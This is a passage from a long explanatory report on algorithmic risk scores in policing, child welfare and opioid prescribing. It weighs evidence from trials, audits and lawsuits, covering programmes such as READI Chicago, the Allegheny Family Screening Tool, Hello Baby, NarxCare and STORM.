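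The men outreach workers chose may have done better partly because they got more of the programme. Many already knew the staff, whereas outreach workers could not find a lot of the men the algorithm had chosen. Outreach workers also tended to leave out men who did not seem ready to change, so they were choosing partly by how much the programme was likely to help each man.

The outreach workers were also good at judging risk. Based on police records, 14% of the men chosen by the algorithm were expected to be involved in a violent gun crime within 18 months, compared with 9% of the men referred by outreach workers. But in the control group, the two sets of men were involved in gun violence at similar rates. The workers evidently knew about dangers, such as a new feud, that the records did not show.

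The algorithm was still useful, because among the men referred by outreach workers, violence fell only for those who also had high risk scores. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the two methods worked better together than either did alone. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so another trial needs to confirm the result. If it holds up, a city could use scores to narrow a long list and then ask people who know the neighbourhood which men would accept help.

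For *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 99 current and former participants. Many described themselves as numb to violence and had trusted nobody outside a small circle before they joined. The researchers suspect that the therapy was crucial, because earlier job programmes did not reduce violence on their own. They found many interviewees through outreach workers, so they probably heard more from men who had stayed in touch than from those who had dropped out.

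Nobody yet knows whether the gains last. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, expected 40-month results in 2023, but Grewal and colleagues were still relying on the original results in November 2025. Other programmes that work without the police have a mixed record. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* cites a study of another Chicago outreach programme, whose participants were no less likely to be shot. Those who finished it were 73% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, though they may have been more determined to change from the start.

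### Pasco County, Florida

Pasco County's sheriff, Chris Nocco, took office in 2011 and promised to use intelligence to stop crime before it happened. His office kept a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, whom a simple scoring system rated as likely to commit more crimes. It also used school and child welfare records to label pupils as likely offenders. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students* reports that one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a crime could mark a child as "at risk". A teacher might see the same facts as reasons to offer extra lessons or a counsellor.

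Deputies repeatedly visited people on the offender list and their families. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) says they looked for reasons to issue citations, such as long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. Robert Jones, whose son was a target, says deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reports that deputies arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times, once over his grass.

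Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented Jones and three other residents in a lawsuit, so his account comes from one side. But he quotes the sheriff's staff. One deputy wrote in an email that the aim was to make people on the list "move away or go to prison." A second boasted in his performance review that he had helped get people evicted from 13 addresses.

In December 2024, just before the trial, the sheriff's office settled. It admitted that deputies' visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights by going beyond what the law allows when officers knock on an innocent person's door, interfering with family relationships, and restricting liberty without due process. The office paid $105,000 and may not start a similar programme again, according to the journalist Mitch Perry.

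### London and Amsterdam

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. It was a list of suspected gang members, each graded red, amber or green by how much harm they were thought likely to cause. The police said it would help them pursue the most violent people and also steer likely victims away from gangs. Nearly four in five of the people on it were Black.

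In 2018, Britain's data protection regulator found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders, which confused the officials who used it, and that the police had shared it too widely. In one case, a council employee in east London had emailed an unredacted version to 44 people. Photographs of it later reached rival gangs through Snapchat. Some people named on it became victims of violence that year, though the regulator could not say whether the leak was the cause.

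The police settled a legal challenge in 2022 and accepted that they had run the Matrix unlawfully, breaching people's right to a private and family life. They scrapped it in February 2024. Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, focuses on the people the police consider most dangerous, whether or not they belong to a gang. This makes its purpose clearer, but likely victims now need another way to get help. In 2025, Amnesty International called for a ban on predictive policing throughout the UK.

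Amsterdam's Top400 began in 2015 and covers children and young adults whom the city considers at risk of becoming serious offenders. The criteria combine contact with the police and other signs of trouble, such as truancy. For a time, the city also used a police risk tool called ProKid to choose some of the children. The city promised families coordinated help, and each young person gets an official who brings together schools, youth services, the police and others.

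Some families have described Amsterdam's Top400 list as closer to surveillance than to help. In a 2022 documentary, *Moeders* ("Mothers"), women whose sons were on the list spoke of frequent police checks and of officials who took an interest in their other children too. Having one official coordinate everything can spare a mother from telling her story to six agencies, but it also makes it difficult for her to accept a tutor without the police knowing. Amsterdam stopped using ProKid but defended the Top400 after the film came out and kept it going.

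### The case for combining help with a threat

There is a serious argument for focused deterrence, the approach behind the home visits. A young man in a feud may want to stop but be unable to back down in front of his friends. If police warn the whole group that the next shooting will bring enforcement against all of them, he has an excuse to stay out, and his friends have a reason to hold him back. A job offer alone gives neither him nor his rivals a reason to hold back. A warning is also fairer than an arrest without notice, and if it works, fewer people go to prison.

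The approach began in Boston in the 1990s, where youth homicides fell by 63%, although they were falling in many other American cities too. In 2015, Papachristos and Kirk compared Chicago gangs whose members had attended warning meetings with similar gangs whose members had not. Over the next year, the gangs that had attended were involved in 23% fewer shootings, and 32% fewer of their members were shot. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan reviewed 24 evaluations in 2018 and found that crime fell moderately on average. None of the 24 was a randomised trial, and the better-designed ones found smaller effects. However, the 2026 review, which does include randomised trials, also supports the approach.

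This evidence is stronger than any in favour of Chicago's 2013 pilot, but it does not show that police should warn people with high risk scores. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the earlier programmes relied on police and community members, not statistical predictions, to choose people. Most of the evaluations also measured crime across an area and did not follow the people who were warned. A warning makes much more sense to a man whose group is in the middle of a feud than it did to McDaniel, who had to ask why he was on the list.

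The evidence also does not separate the effect of the services from the effect of the threat. Evaluations of focused deterrence usually compare the whole package with ordinary policing, so a fall in shootings could come from the warning, the services, the involvement of respected local people or the combination. The English trial has the same limitation. In READI, services without a threat helped some men, but they were far more intensive than the services that usually come with a warning. In the 2013 pilot, police attention with almost no services did not protect people, but most of them never received a clear warning.

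Separating the effects of warnings and services would take a very large trial. A city could randomly assign men to receive a warning, a service, both or neither. Suppose that 11% of men who received neither would be shot within 20 months, and that a warning or a service reduced this by a fifth, to 8.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups, at the usual standard of *p* < 0.05, researchers would need about 2,900 men in each group. The full trial would need more than 11,500 men, nearly five times as many as READI's trial.

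Acceptance of help is much easier to measure than shootings, and it hints at how threats affect people's willingness to take up an offer. Of the men offered READI, 55% started it. At the English sites, where the programme included police enforcement, 29% had accepted support. But READI paid men a wage to attend, so the difference may have little to do with the police.

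## Child welfare: one kind of model for investigations and for offers of help

A child welfare investigation affects at least two people, whose interests may conflict, whereas police visits and job offers go to the person with the score. A child in danger may be safer once an investigator has seen the home, but the parent faces an inquiry that can end with the child being removed from it.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States. If a formal investigation there confirms abuse or neglect, the person responsible usually goes on a state register, which can keep them out of some jobs. In extreme cases, the county can ask a court to end parental rights. But a child may die if the county wrongly ignores a report.

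About a third of American children have contact with the child protection system by age 18. Agencies are 88% more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services calls it the first tool of its kind in child welfare decisions on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The Richard King Mellon Foundation supported the county's search for a developer. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team the county chose, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The two have since written much of the research on such tools.

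The process starts when someone, such as a teacher, doctor or relative, reports a family. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For the other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool is meant to inform only this decision. Between 2010 and 2019, the county investigated 44% of these reports, and in about 5% of them a child left home within three months.

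The screener reads the allegation and looks through the family's history in the county's data warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other public services. The screener then runs the tool, which uses records about everyone named in the report to estimate the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool does not use race as an input.

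The tool turns these estimates into scores from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in a set of older records, so a child with a score of 20 ranks in the top 5%. Even so, *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit linked to the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score from their homes. If a report covers several children, only the highest score counts.

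The score and the children's ages determine the default rule:

| Scores in the household | Ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 18 or more | At least one under 16 | A "high risk" notice without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves closing the report |
| All 12 or lower | All 7 or older | A "low risk" notice without a number | Close the report, though the screener can investigate without a supervisor's approval |
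| Anything else | Any | The highest score | None |

Screeners need a supervisor's approval to override the default of investigating a high-scoring family, but they can override the default of not investigating a low-scoring family on their own.

The county's web page says that the score estimates a child's chance of "harm", but the model was trained to predict removal from home. Removal is better evidence of danger than a phone call to report a concern, because a court has to approve it. It is still an imperfect measure of harm, since a child can suffer for years without anyone noticing and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

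### Hello Baby

The same department uses a very similar model to offer help. *Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal profile of the programme, gives the reasons. From 2009 to 2016, almost 80% of the children who died of abuse or neglect in the county were under three. In half of the cases where a child died or was seriously injured, nobody had ever reported the family, so the hotline had no chance to help.

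The county launched Hello Baby as a pilot in September 2020 and in February 2022 extended it to every family with a newborn. A five-year grant supported it until September 2024, and the county has since received state funding. Mothers learn about the programme in hospital and get a postcard they can return to opt out of scoring. If they don't opt out, the model scores the baby about six weeks after birth.

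Families with a score of 19 or 20 can get help with rent, childcare and treatment, as well as a team that includes a social worker and a therapist. Families with a score of 17 or 18 can use local family centres, which offer home visits, legal help and supplies such as nappies. Everyone else can get advice by phone or text message.

| | Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the scoring | A report about the family | A birth |
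| Outcome label | Removal within two years | Removal before the child's third birthday |
| Response to the highest scores | An investigation by default | An offer of intensive support |
| Who contacts the family | A county investigator | A community organisation |
| Does it need the family's consent? | No | Yes, to enrol |

Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues built the Hello Baby model from records of 52,520 births and tested it on 13,155 of them (*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, 2025). Among the 5% with the highest scores, 19.9% of the children were removed from home before their third birthday. These cases made up 54% of all removals before that age.

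In a group of about 660 families, courts removed children from about 130, and the other 530 were false positives. Vaithianathan and colleagues consider false positives unlikely to harm families, because those families are only offered more services than they need. If the county used the same list to open investigations, it would investigate 530 families whose children courts would not have removed.

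The model was trained to predict which children a court will take from their parents, but it also identifies mothers who are in serious danger themselves. Mothers in the top 5% of scores were about 15 times as likely as the other 95% to need homelessness services, 30 times as likely to go to jail and 27 times as likely to die. The last figure is very uncertain, because only about 22 mothers died. Children of mothers in the top 5% were about 5.5 times as likely as the other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment.

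### Are the two programmes separate?

Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services". The script for staff who phone parents, in Allegheny County's *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020), says that the services are "completely voluntary". The organisations that run the services also did not want to look like part of the child welfare agency. Hello Baby is a supportive response when judged by what happens if someone refuses.

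The data are much less separate than the services, since both models use the county's data warehouse, including its child welfare records. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe how families can opt out of Hello Baby but mention no rule that keeps its scores from call screeners. Such a rule may exist elsewhere, but it would offer limited protection because the screening tool can calculate a similar score from many of the same records as soon as someone reports a family.

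It may matter more whether taking part leaves a record. According to Lysy, the organisations share data with the county under contract. Some remove names first, and others ask families to sign a consent form. A mother who accepts addiction treatment through Hello Baby would want to know whether a call screener could see that she had needed it. As Veale warned, she will also spend more time with staff who can report her.

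Parents worry that asking for help could lead to losing their children. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) describes Latasha, who told hospital staff after giving birth that she was struggling with food and childcare, then wondered whether she had said too much and might lose her children. Two weeks later, she received a gift basket. Kathleen Creamer, a lawyer who represents accused parents in Philadelphia, told ProPublica that laws requiring professionals to report suspected neglect make parents "afraid to seek help".

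Some officials object to scoring newborns at all. California's Department of Social Services called it unethical to score every family and then approach those with no child welfare history, according to a statement quoted by NCCPR, a group that campaigns against what it sees as needless removals. Allegheny responds that it tells parents about the scoring, lets them opt out and needs their consent before it enrols them. This addresses coercion well but privacy less well, since families are scored unless they opt out, and an exhausted mother can easily forget a postcard about it.

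### Who accepts the help, and does it work?

Lery and Benatar (2026), in *Hello Baby*, studied take-up for the Urban Institute, a research organisation, using programme records, 81 interviews and focus groups with 40 parents. By 2023, staff were reaching 79% of the highest-risk families. Of those they reached, 41% enrolled, and 36% of those who enrolled went on to use further services, mainly case management and help with basic needs. For every 100 families, that works out as follows:

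| | Score of 19 or 20 | Score of 17 or 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reached | 79 | 66 |
| Enrolled | 32 | 15 |
| Went on to use further services | 12 | 4 |

The county met its goal of enrolling 30% of the highest-risk families, but most of these families did not enrol. Some may not have needed help, and others may have felt as Latasha did. Outreach workers also struggled with out-of-date phone numbers and addresses.

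Lery and Benatar report that a separate study found significant reductions in families' involvement with child protection. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), of the research centre Chapin Hall, presented its results in a conference paper also titled *Hello Baby*. According to a presentation by Allegheny County (2024), researchers compare children born before the programme's launch with children born afterwards, whether or not their families enrolled. This avoids crediting the programme with the good outcomes of parents who were already keen to get help.

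But nobody assigned families to Hello Baby at random, and it launched during the pandemic, when family life and child protection were changing in many other ways. Less involvement with child protection could also reflect fewer reports rather than less harm to children. The results are promising, but a randomised trial would be much more convincing.

### Did the screening tool narrow racial gaps?

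Black people make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the county's neglect reports involve a Black child. Critics feared that the screening tool would make this imbalance worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool was introduced to see whether the gap between Black and white children changed. They assumed that the gap would have stayed about the same without the tool.

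| Gap between Black and white children | Before the tool | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations, all reports | 10.9 percentage points | 3.3 points smaller |
| Investigations, among similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | 3.1 points smaller |
| Investigations, scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 points | 6.0 points smaller |
| Removals within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points smaller |

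For removals, they also used reports of abuse as a control group, because the county has to investigate all of them whatever the tool predicts. The resulting estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, though the improvement among the highest scores lasted.

The default seems to explain most of the change. Before the tool, screeners were more likely to investigate a high-scoring Black family than a high-scoring white one. Afterwards, the same default applied to both. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that the tool led to investigations of a disproportionate number of high-risk white families. This can narrow the gap without sparing many Black families an investigation.

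The tool also seems to have reduced mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as wrongly closed if the child was removed from home within the next six months. These cases fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children. Investigations that did not lead to removal within six months also fell slightly for both groups.

Among the highest-scoring families, however, investigations without a removal became more common. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may still benefit, because an investigation can lead to services. They also found fewer investigations in which the county confirmed no allegation. They conclude that the tool probably left both Black and white children better off, but acknowledge that nobody knows the full harms and benefits of an investigation.

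Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. According to the county's own summary, Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the tool cut the gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports by 83%. The reduction given in the researchers' paper is smaller, at 65%.

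The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023). It compared about 20,000 children reported after an update to the tool with about 31,000 reported before the county had a tool. Racial differences generally narrowed in this comparison too. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of the high-risk default.

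Yet the share of investigated children whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 points. Some families may therefore have gone through an investigation and received no help. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince caution that they could not fully separate the effects of the tool from those of the pandemic and other policy changes. Acceptance for services also fell after reports of abuse, which the tool did not affect.

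### Can a score help without a default?

The best evidence for these tools comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial with 4,681 families in another American county. Staff there could see a score but had no default to follow. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built this tool too, and it also predicts removal within two years. The trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and Princeton's Center for Health and Wellbeing paid for it.

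Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions.

Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams did not investigate more families, so the improvement seems to have come from investigating different ones. A drop in injury admissions is stronger evidence than a fall in removals, because admissions don't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the parents.

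The teams did not simply investigate more of the families with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that having the score let them think about other things, such as how a family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills suspect that the teams were looking for children whom an investigation would help, as well as those at highest risk. If so, they were estimating the treatment effect, which the score left out.

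Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to investigate, or if every score above a threshold had led to an investigation. People with access to the score probably did better than either. The trial provides weaker evidence about race, because only 4% of the children were Black. But teams with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm.

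This is awkward for Allegheny, where most of the effect seems to have come from the default. Both findings could be right, because a default can make screeners treat similar families alike, and discretion can help them notice which child would benefit from a visit. Allegheny could compare the two by removing the default for a random selection of high-scoring reports while still showing screeners the score.

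Haim and Vaithianathan studied a risk score that staff in a western county could largely ignore. The county introduced the tool in December 2021 and, for technical reasons, could show scores only in morning meetings. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they report that access to the tool led to fewer investigations of low-risk families and more use of a gentler, informal assessment. Access had no clear effect on high-risk families, and the effects faded. They suggest that agencies consider a default like Allegheny's, which staff could override if they gave a reason.

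The researchers' evidence is much weaker than the trial's. After the tool came into use, morning teams chose to investigate 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were the same. To tell whether the tool caused any of this difference, the researchers needed to know how the sessions differed before the tool, but the old timestamps were unreliable. The paper's summary says it compares changes in the two sessions over time, while its discussion of limitations says the timestamps made such a comparison impossible.

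When teams consulted the tool, about 16 of 4,424 children left home within 75 days, compared with about 10 of 7,819 when teams did not consult it. But teams chose when to consult the tool, and they may have done so more often when a case already worried them.

### The audit and the replies

The ACLU audit used the county's data to examine choices that the Allegheny tool's developers had treated as technical. One was to classify a whole household by its highest-scoring child. In the audit's example, a caller reports a concern about a five-year-old in a household with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The family counts as high risk because of the teenager, whom the caller may never have mentioned. Under this rule, 33% of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

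Before the county had the tool, it required staff to assess every child in a household. That explains why the county scores every child, but it could still show the screener three numbers instead of one notice.

The audit also criticised the use of jail and mental health records, which reflect whom public agencies have dealt with. An Associated Press investigation, published with the Pulitzer Center, listed similar sources, including addiction treatment records and Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Rittenhouse and colleagues respond that screeners could already see everything the tool uses, but had little time to read it and little guidance on how to weigh it.

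This is a reasonable reply about access, but it does not address the lack of any record in the data warehouse when a parent pays for a private therapist. When some of the same developers built Hello Baby, they left out health data for this reason, since the county had it only for people who used publicly funded care.

Another objection is that parents cannot change their pasts. A mother who spent time in jail ten years ago may have a higher score however well she is doing now. Screeners already looked at old records before 2016, and family history helps predict removal. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score even seems to have prompted teams to ask what had changed. But in Allegheny, a screener who thinks a high-scoring mother has turned her life around still needs a supervisor to agree.

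The auditors also worry about a feedback loop, because investigations prompted by the tool can lead to removals, and the next version is trained on those removals. The county limits this effect by hiding the scores from investigators. Research on similar models links high scores to children's deaths and injuries, so the scores do not just reflect the agency's habits. A feedback loop is still possible, though, because the tool influences whose home an investigator enters.

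The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none when they published. On its website, the county cites an independent ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach.

A separate dispute is about the screeners who use the tool. A 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues found that screeners' decisions produced smaller racial gaps than strictly following the scores would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the tool to work alone, so the fair comparison is with decisions made before it existed. Both can be right, because screeners with the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than either screeners without it or the tool alone would.

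Concerns about race have still affected policy. Oregon stopped using a screening algorithm, and California abandoned plans for one partly for this reason. NCCPR (2025) wrote in May that the US Justice Department was reportedly investigating Allegheny's tool.

### New York's scores for open cases

New York City's Administration for Children's Services uses scores later in the process, after a family has come to its attention. After two children died, the agency built a model in 2018 to find the cases at highest risk of severe harm. Academics from two local universities advised the agency, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*. The digital rights group EFF says the model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's physical and mental health. Families with high scores get closer scrutiny.

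In The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), Joyce McMillan, who campaigns for parents, objected to the algorithm's use of neighbourhoods. "My neighborhood alone makes me more likely to be abusive or neglectful?" she asked. Researchers usually defend such scores by arguing that caseworkers have prejudices too, and that a score can make their decisions more consistent. Allegheny's evaluations offer some support for this argument, but they tested a different model at a different stage, and they don't show that a New York family benefits from closer scrutiny.

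The secrecy is harder to defend. Several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the algorithm from The Markup. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in court, says in its summary of the report that nothing the city disclosed in its cases had ever suggested the use of a score. City law requires yearly disclosures about AI, but Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* says that they lack details about the training data and how caseworkers use the results. A parent who does not know about a score cannot correct an error in it, whereas Eric Loomis could at least check the answers in his COMPAS report.

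A second look at open investigations may be justified, since an overworked caseworker can miss signs of danger. A senior reviewer could also notice that a family needs childcare rather than a court case. To show whether reviews lead more often to help or to court action, the city could publish how many flagged families received extra services, went to court or had a child removed, alongside the same figures for similar families without a flag.

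### What happens to investigated parents

Most of these evaluations measure what happens to children or what agencies decide. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) comes closest to measuring harm to parents. It compares children just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. Over the next two months, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and received more preventive healthcare, but their parents were more likely to go to jail.

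The researchers think the investigations uncovered crimes in the home. They attribute the improvement in children's health to the investigations themselves, not to jailing parents or removing children. For some families, then, the same visit protected a child and led to a parent's punishment. Jail may have been justified if the parent had beaten the child. It is harder to see how jail helped if an investigator looking into a lack of food found an unrelated offence.

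Independent Women (2025), a conservative group, cited the study to dispute the belief that investigations hurt families. Its article criticised New York for steering more cases towards support that parents can refuse, saying this left children in unsafe homes. The study supports the claim that investigations can protect children, at least in the short term, but two months of children's health records cannot show how an investigation affects parents. The article also noted that the research team included staff from Allegheny's Department of Human Services, which runs the tool.

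None of the evaluations described here measures whether investigated parents lose their jobs, become ill or start avoiding doctors. Allegheny already has records that researchers could use to compare parents just above and just below the threshold on homelessness, use of publicly funded mental health care, and enrolment in Hello Baby after having another child. If parents just above the threshold were less likely to enrol, the county's investigations would be deterring families from accepting its offers of help.

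## Healthcare: scores that bring care and scores that end it

In Allegheny County, some people investigate families and others offer them help, but in medicine one doctor can often either provide care or end it. A doctor who sees a high opioid risk score can prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and arrange addiction treatment. Or the doctor can stop the patient's painkillers or refuse to see the patient again.

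Two American scores for patients who take opioids have led to very different responses. NarxCare, a commercial product, shows a number to the doctor or pharmacist deciding about a prescription. STORM, which the Department of Veterans Affairs built for its own hospitals, picks out patients for a team of clinicians to review.

### NarxCare

In the early 2000s, American states began to build databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. Doctors, pharmacists and law enforcement could look up a patient in them, as McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*. NarxCare, owned by the company Bamboo Health, turns these records into scores. Its Overdose Risk Score runs from 0 to 999 and estimates a patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

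*Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* lists the score's inputs as the doses of opioids, sedatives and stimulants, overlaps between prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Bamboo Health published more details in September 2023. According to Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, the company compared more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses with 500,000 patients who had not, matched by age and sex. It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to weight each input.

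Most American patients who take opioids probably have a score. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US prescription monitoring programmes have adopted NarxCare, though Wang and colleagues mention only "over 20 states".

Several of the inputs can indicate either misuse or serious illness. A patient who sees a surgeon, a cancer specialist and a family doctor, and whose local pharmacy keeps running out of stock, can have much the same record as someone who collects pills to sell. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), Oliva infers from the inputs that they probably inflate the scores of women and racial minorities with complex pain, people in rural areas, people with poor insurance, and people with disabilities or mental illness. As of 2023, McElfresh and colleagues knew of no public study that compared the score's accuracy between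 groups.

### How accurate is the score?

McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all based on a small set of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive of opioid-related harm, about as good as simpler lists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether patients did better when their doctors saw the score.

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from the published details, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of flagged patients have the predicted outcome. The rebuilt models had precisions between 0.01 and 0.32, even after the researchers added facts about patients' neighbourhoods and tried more complex methods.

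This does not prove that the company's figure is wrong. California's database does not record overdose deaths, so the team used it to predict who would start medication for opioid addiction instead. They used the insurance claims to predict opioid-related diagnoses. Bamboo Health may also use inputs or methods that it has not published.

Precision also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a model flags 60% of people who will die of an overdose and 1% of everyone else. In a dataset with 100 deaths and 10,000 survivors, it flags 60 people who died and 100 who did not, a precision of 38%. Among ordinary patients, there might be 100,000 survivors for every 100 deaths. The model would then flag the same 60 deaths but 1,000 survivors, a precision of about 6%. NarxCare's developers trained it on about one death for every 100 survivors, so its published precision may not hold for a doctor's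 own patients.

### "Raising awareness"

Bamboo Health says in its marketing materials that the score is only for "raising awareness" and is not a basis for clinical decisions. But McElfresh and colleagues point out that the company's user guides recommend specific actions for different score ranges. This makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the score only informs.

Some doctors already use prescription records to justify refusing treatment or dismissing a patient, and McElfresh and colleagues expect some to use the score the same way. A pharmacist who overestimates a patient's risk may also decline to fill a prescription. Reports of patients losing pain treatment because of their scores are mounting, according to Wang and colleagues, but such reports cannot show how often this happens.

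The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported the best-known case in Wired in 2021. Kathryn, a woman in Michigan, went to hospital in severe pain from endometriosis. After a few days, staff stopped her opioids and sent her home, and her gynaecologist later dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn came to believe that her score was high because the database had recorded her dogs' medicines under her name.

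Kathryn's score appears to have been a false positive, but dismissing her as a patient would have been a poor response even to a correct score. If she had been addicted to opioids, she would have needed a doctor even more.

There is also a case for scoring patients. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* says that the 2016 opioid prescribing guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at first led to blanket limits on doses and supplies for new patients, and suggests that individual risk estimates could support more nuanced decisions. A doctor who would otherwise be wary of everyone might feel able to treat a patient with a low score. Olinger (2026) reports in *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* that restrictive rules are still a problem for some patients with chronic pain.

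Critics of the scores can still support the databases behind them. The California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022), a doctors' group, asked the state for more information about NarxCare's scores but strongly supported prescription monitoring. A doctor who can see that a patient already takes a sedative can avoid a dangerous combination without any score.

### Does the FDA regulate it?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians if the software meets four conditions. Under one of the conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

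In 2022, the FDA said in guidance that software giving a risk score for a specific disease or condition did not qualify for the exemption, which suggested that NarxCare was a medical device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency deleted that statement on 6 January 2026. The new guidance does not say that risk scores qualify, but the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against some of them.

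The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version issued on 29 January, gives the example of a score that predicts future heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The agency would not regulate that score, but it would regulate one that predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. The guidance does not mention opioids.

Bamboo Health could argue that its score resembles the permitted heart score, since it uses ordinary medical records and is not for emergencies. Critics could answer that the FDA expects clinicians to get a plain-language account of the data and testing behind a recommendation, even when the software is proprietary. Wang and colleagues say that key elements of NarxCare are still secret. Their paper came out in February 2026 but describes the FDA's policy on risk scores before it changed in January. The change makes it less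 likely that the FDA will require Bamboo Health to prove that the score works.

### STORM

STORM estimates the chance that a patient who takes opioids will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. Its developers used the records of 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone who had an opioid prescription from the veterans' health system in 2010. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the model identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later had such an event as earlier methods did.

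The screen shows the patient's risk as a percentage, the main reasons for it, and possible next steps such as a naloxone kit, a safety plan or addiction treatment. McElfresh and colleagues note that the model is less accurate for veterans who are older, female or not white.

In March 2018, the department told its medical centres to review every patient in the top 1% of risk. Clinicians with different specialities look at the patient's risks, prescriptions and care, and decide together whether to change the treatment.

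Researchers tested this policy in a randomised trial at all 140 medical centres. Each centre began by reviewing the top 1%, then had to extend the reviews to the top 5% in either February or August 2019, with the date assigned at random. This staggered rollout is called a stepped-wedge design. The trial followed 44,042 patients between the top 1% and the top 5% for up to 127 days.

| | Before the centre extended its reviews | After |
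|---|---|---|
| Received a case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had a serious event on record, such as an overdose or a fall | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The raw death rates before and after the change are almost the same. But the "after" figures come from later months, so the researchers adjusted for time, as well as for differences between patients and between centres. The adjusted odds of death were 22% lower after the change (95% confidence interval 6% to 35% lower). This is one of the few randomised results in which acting on a risk score seems to have saved lives.

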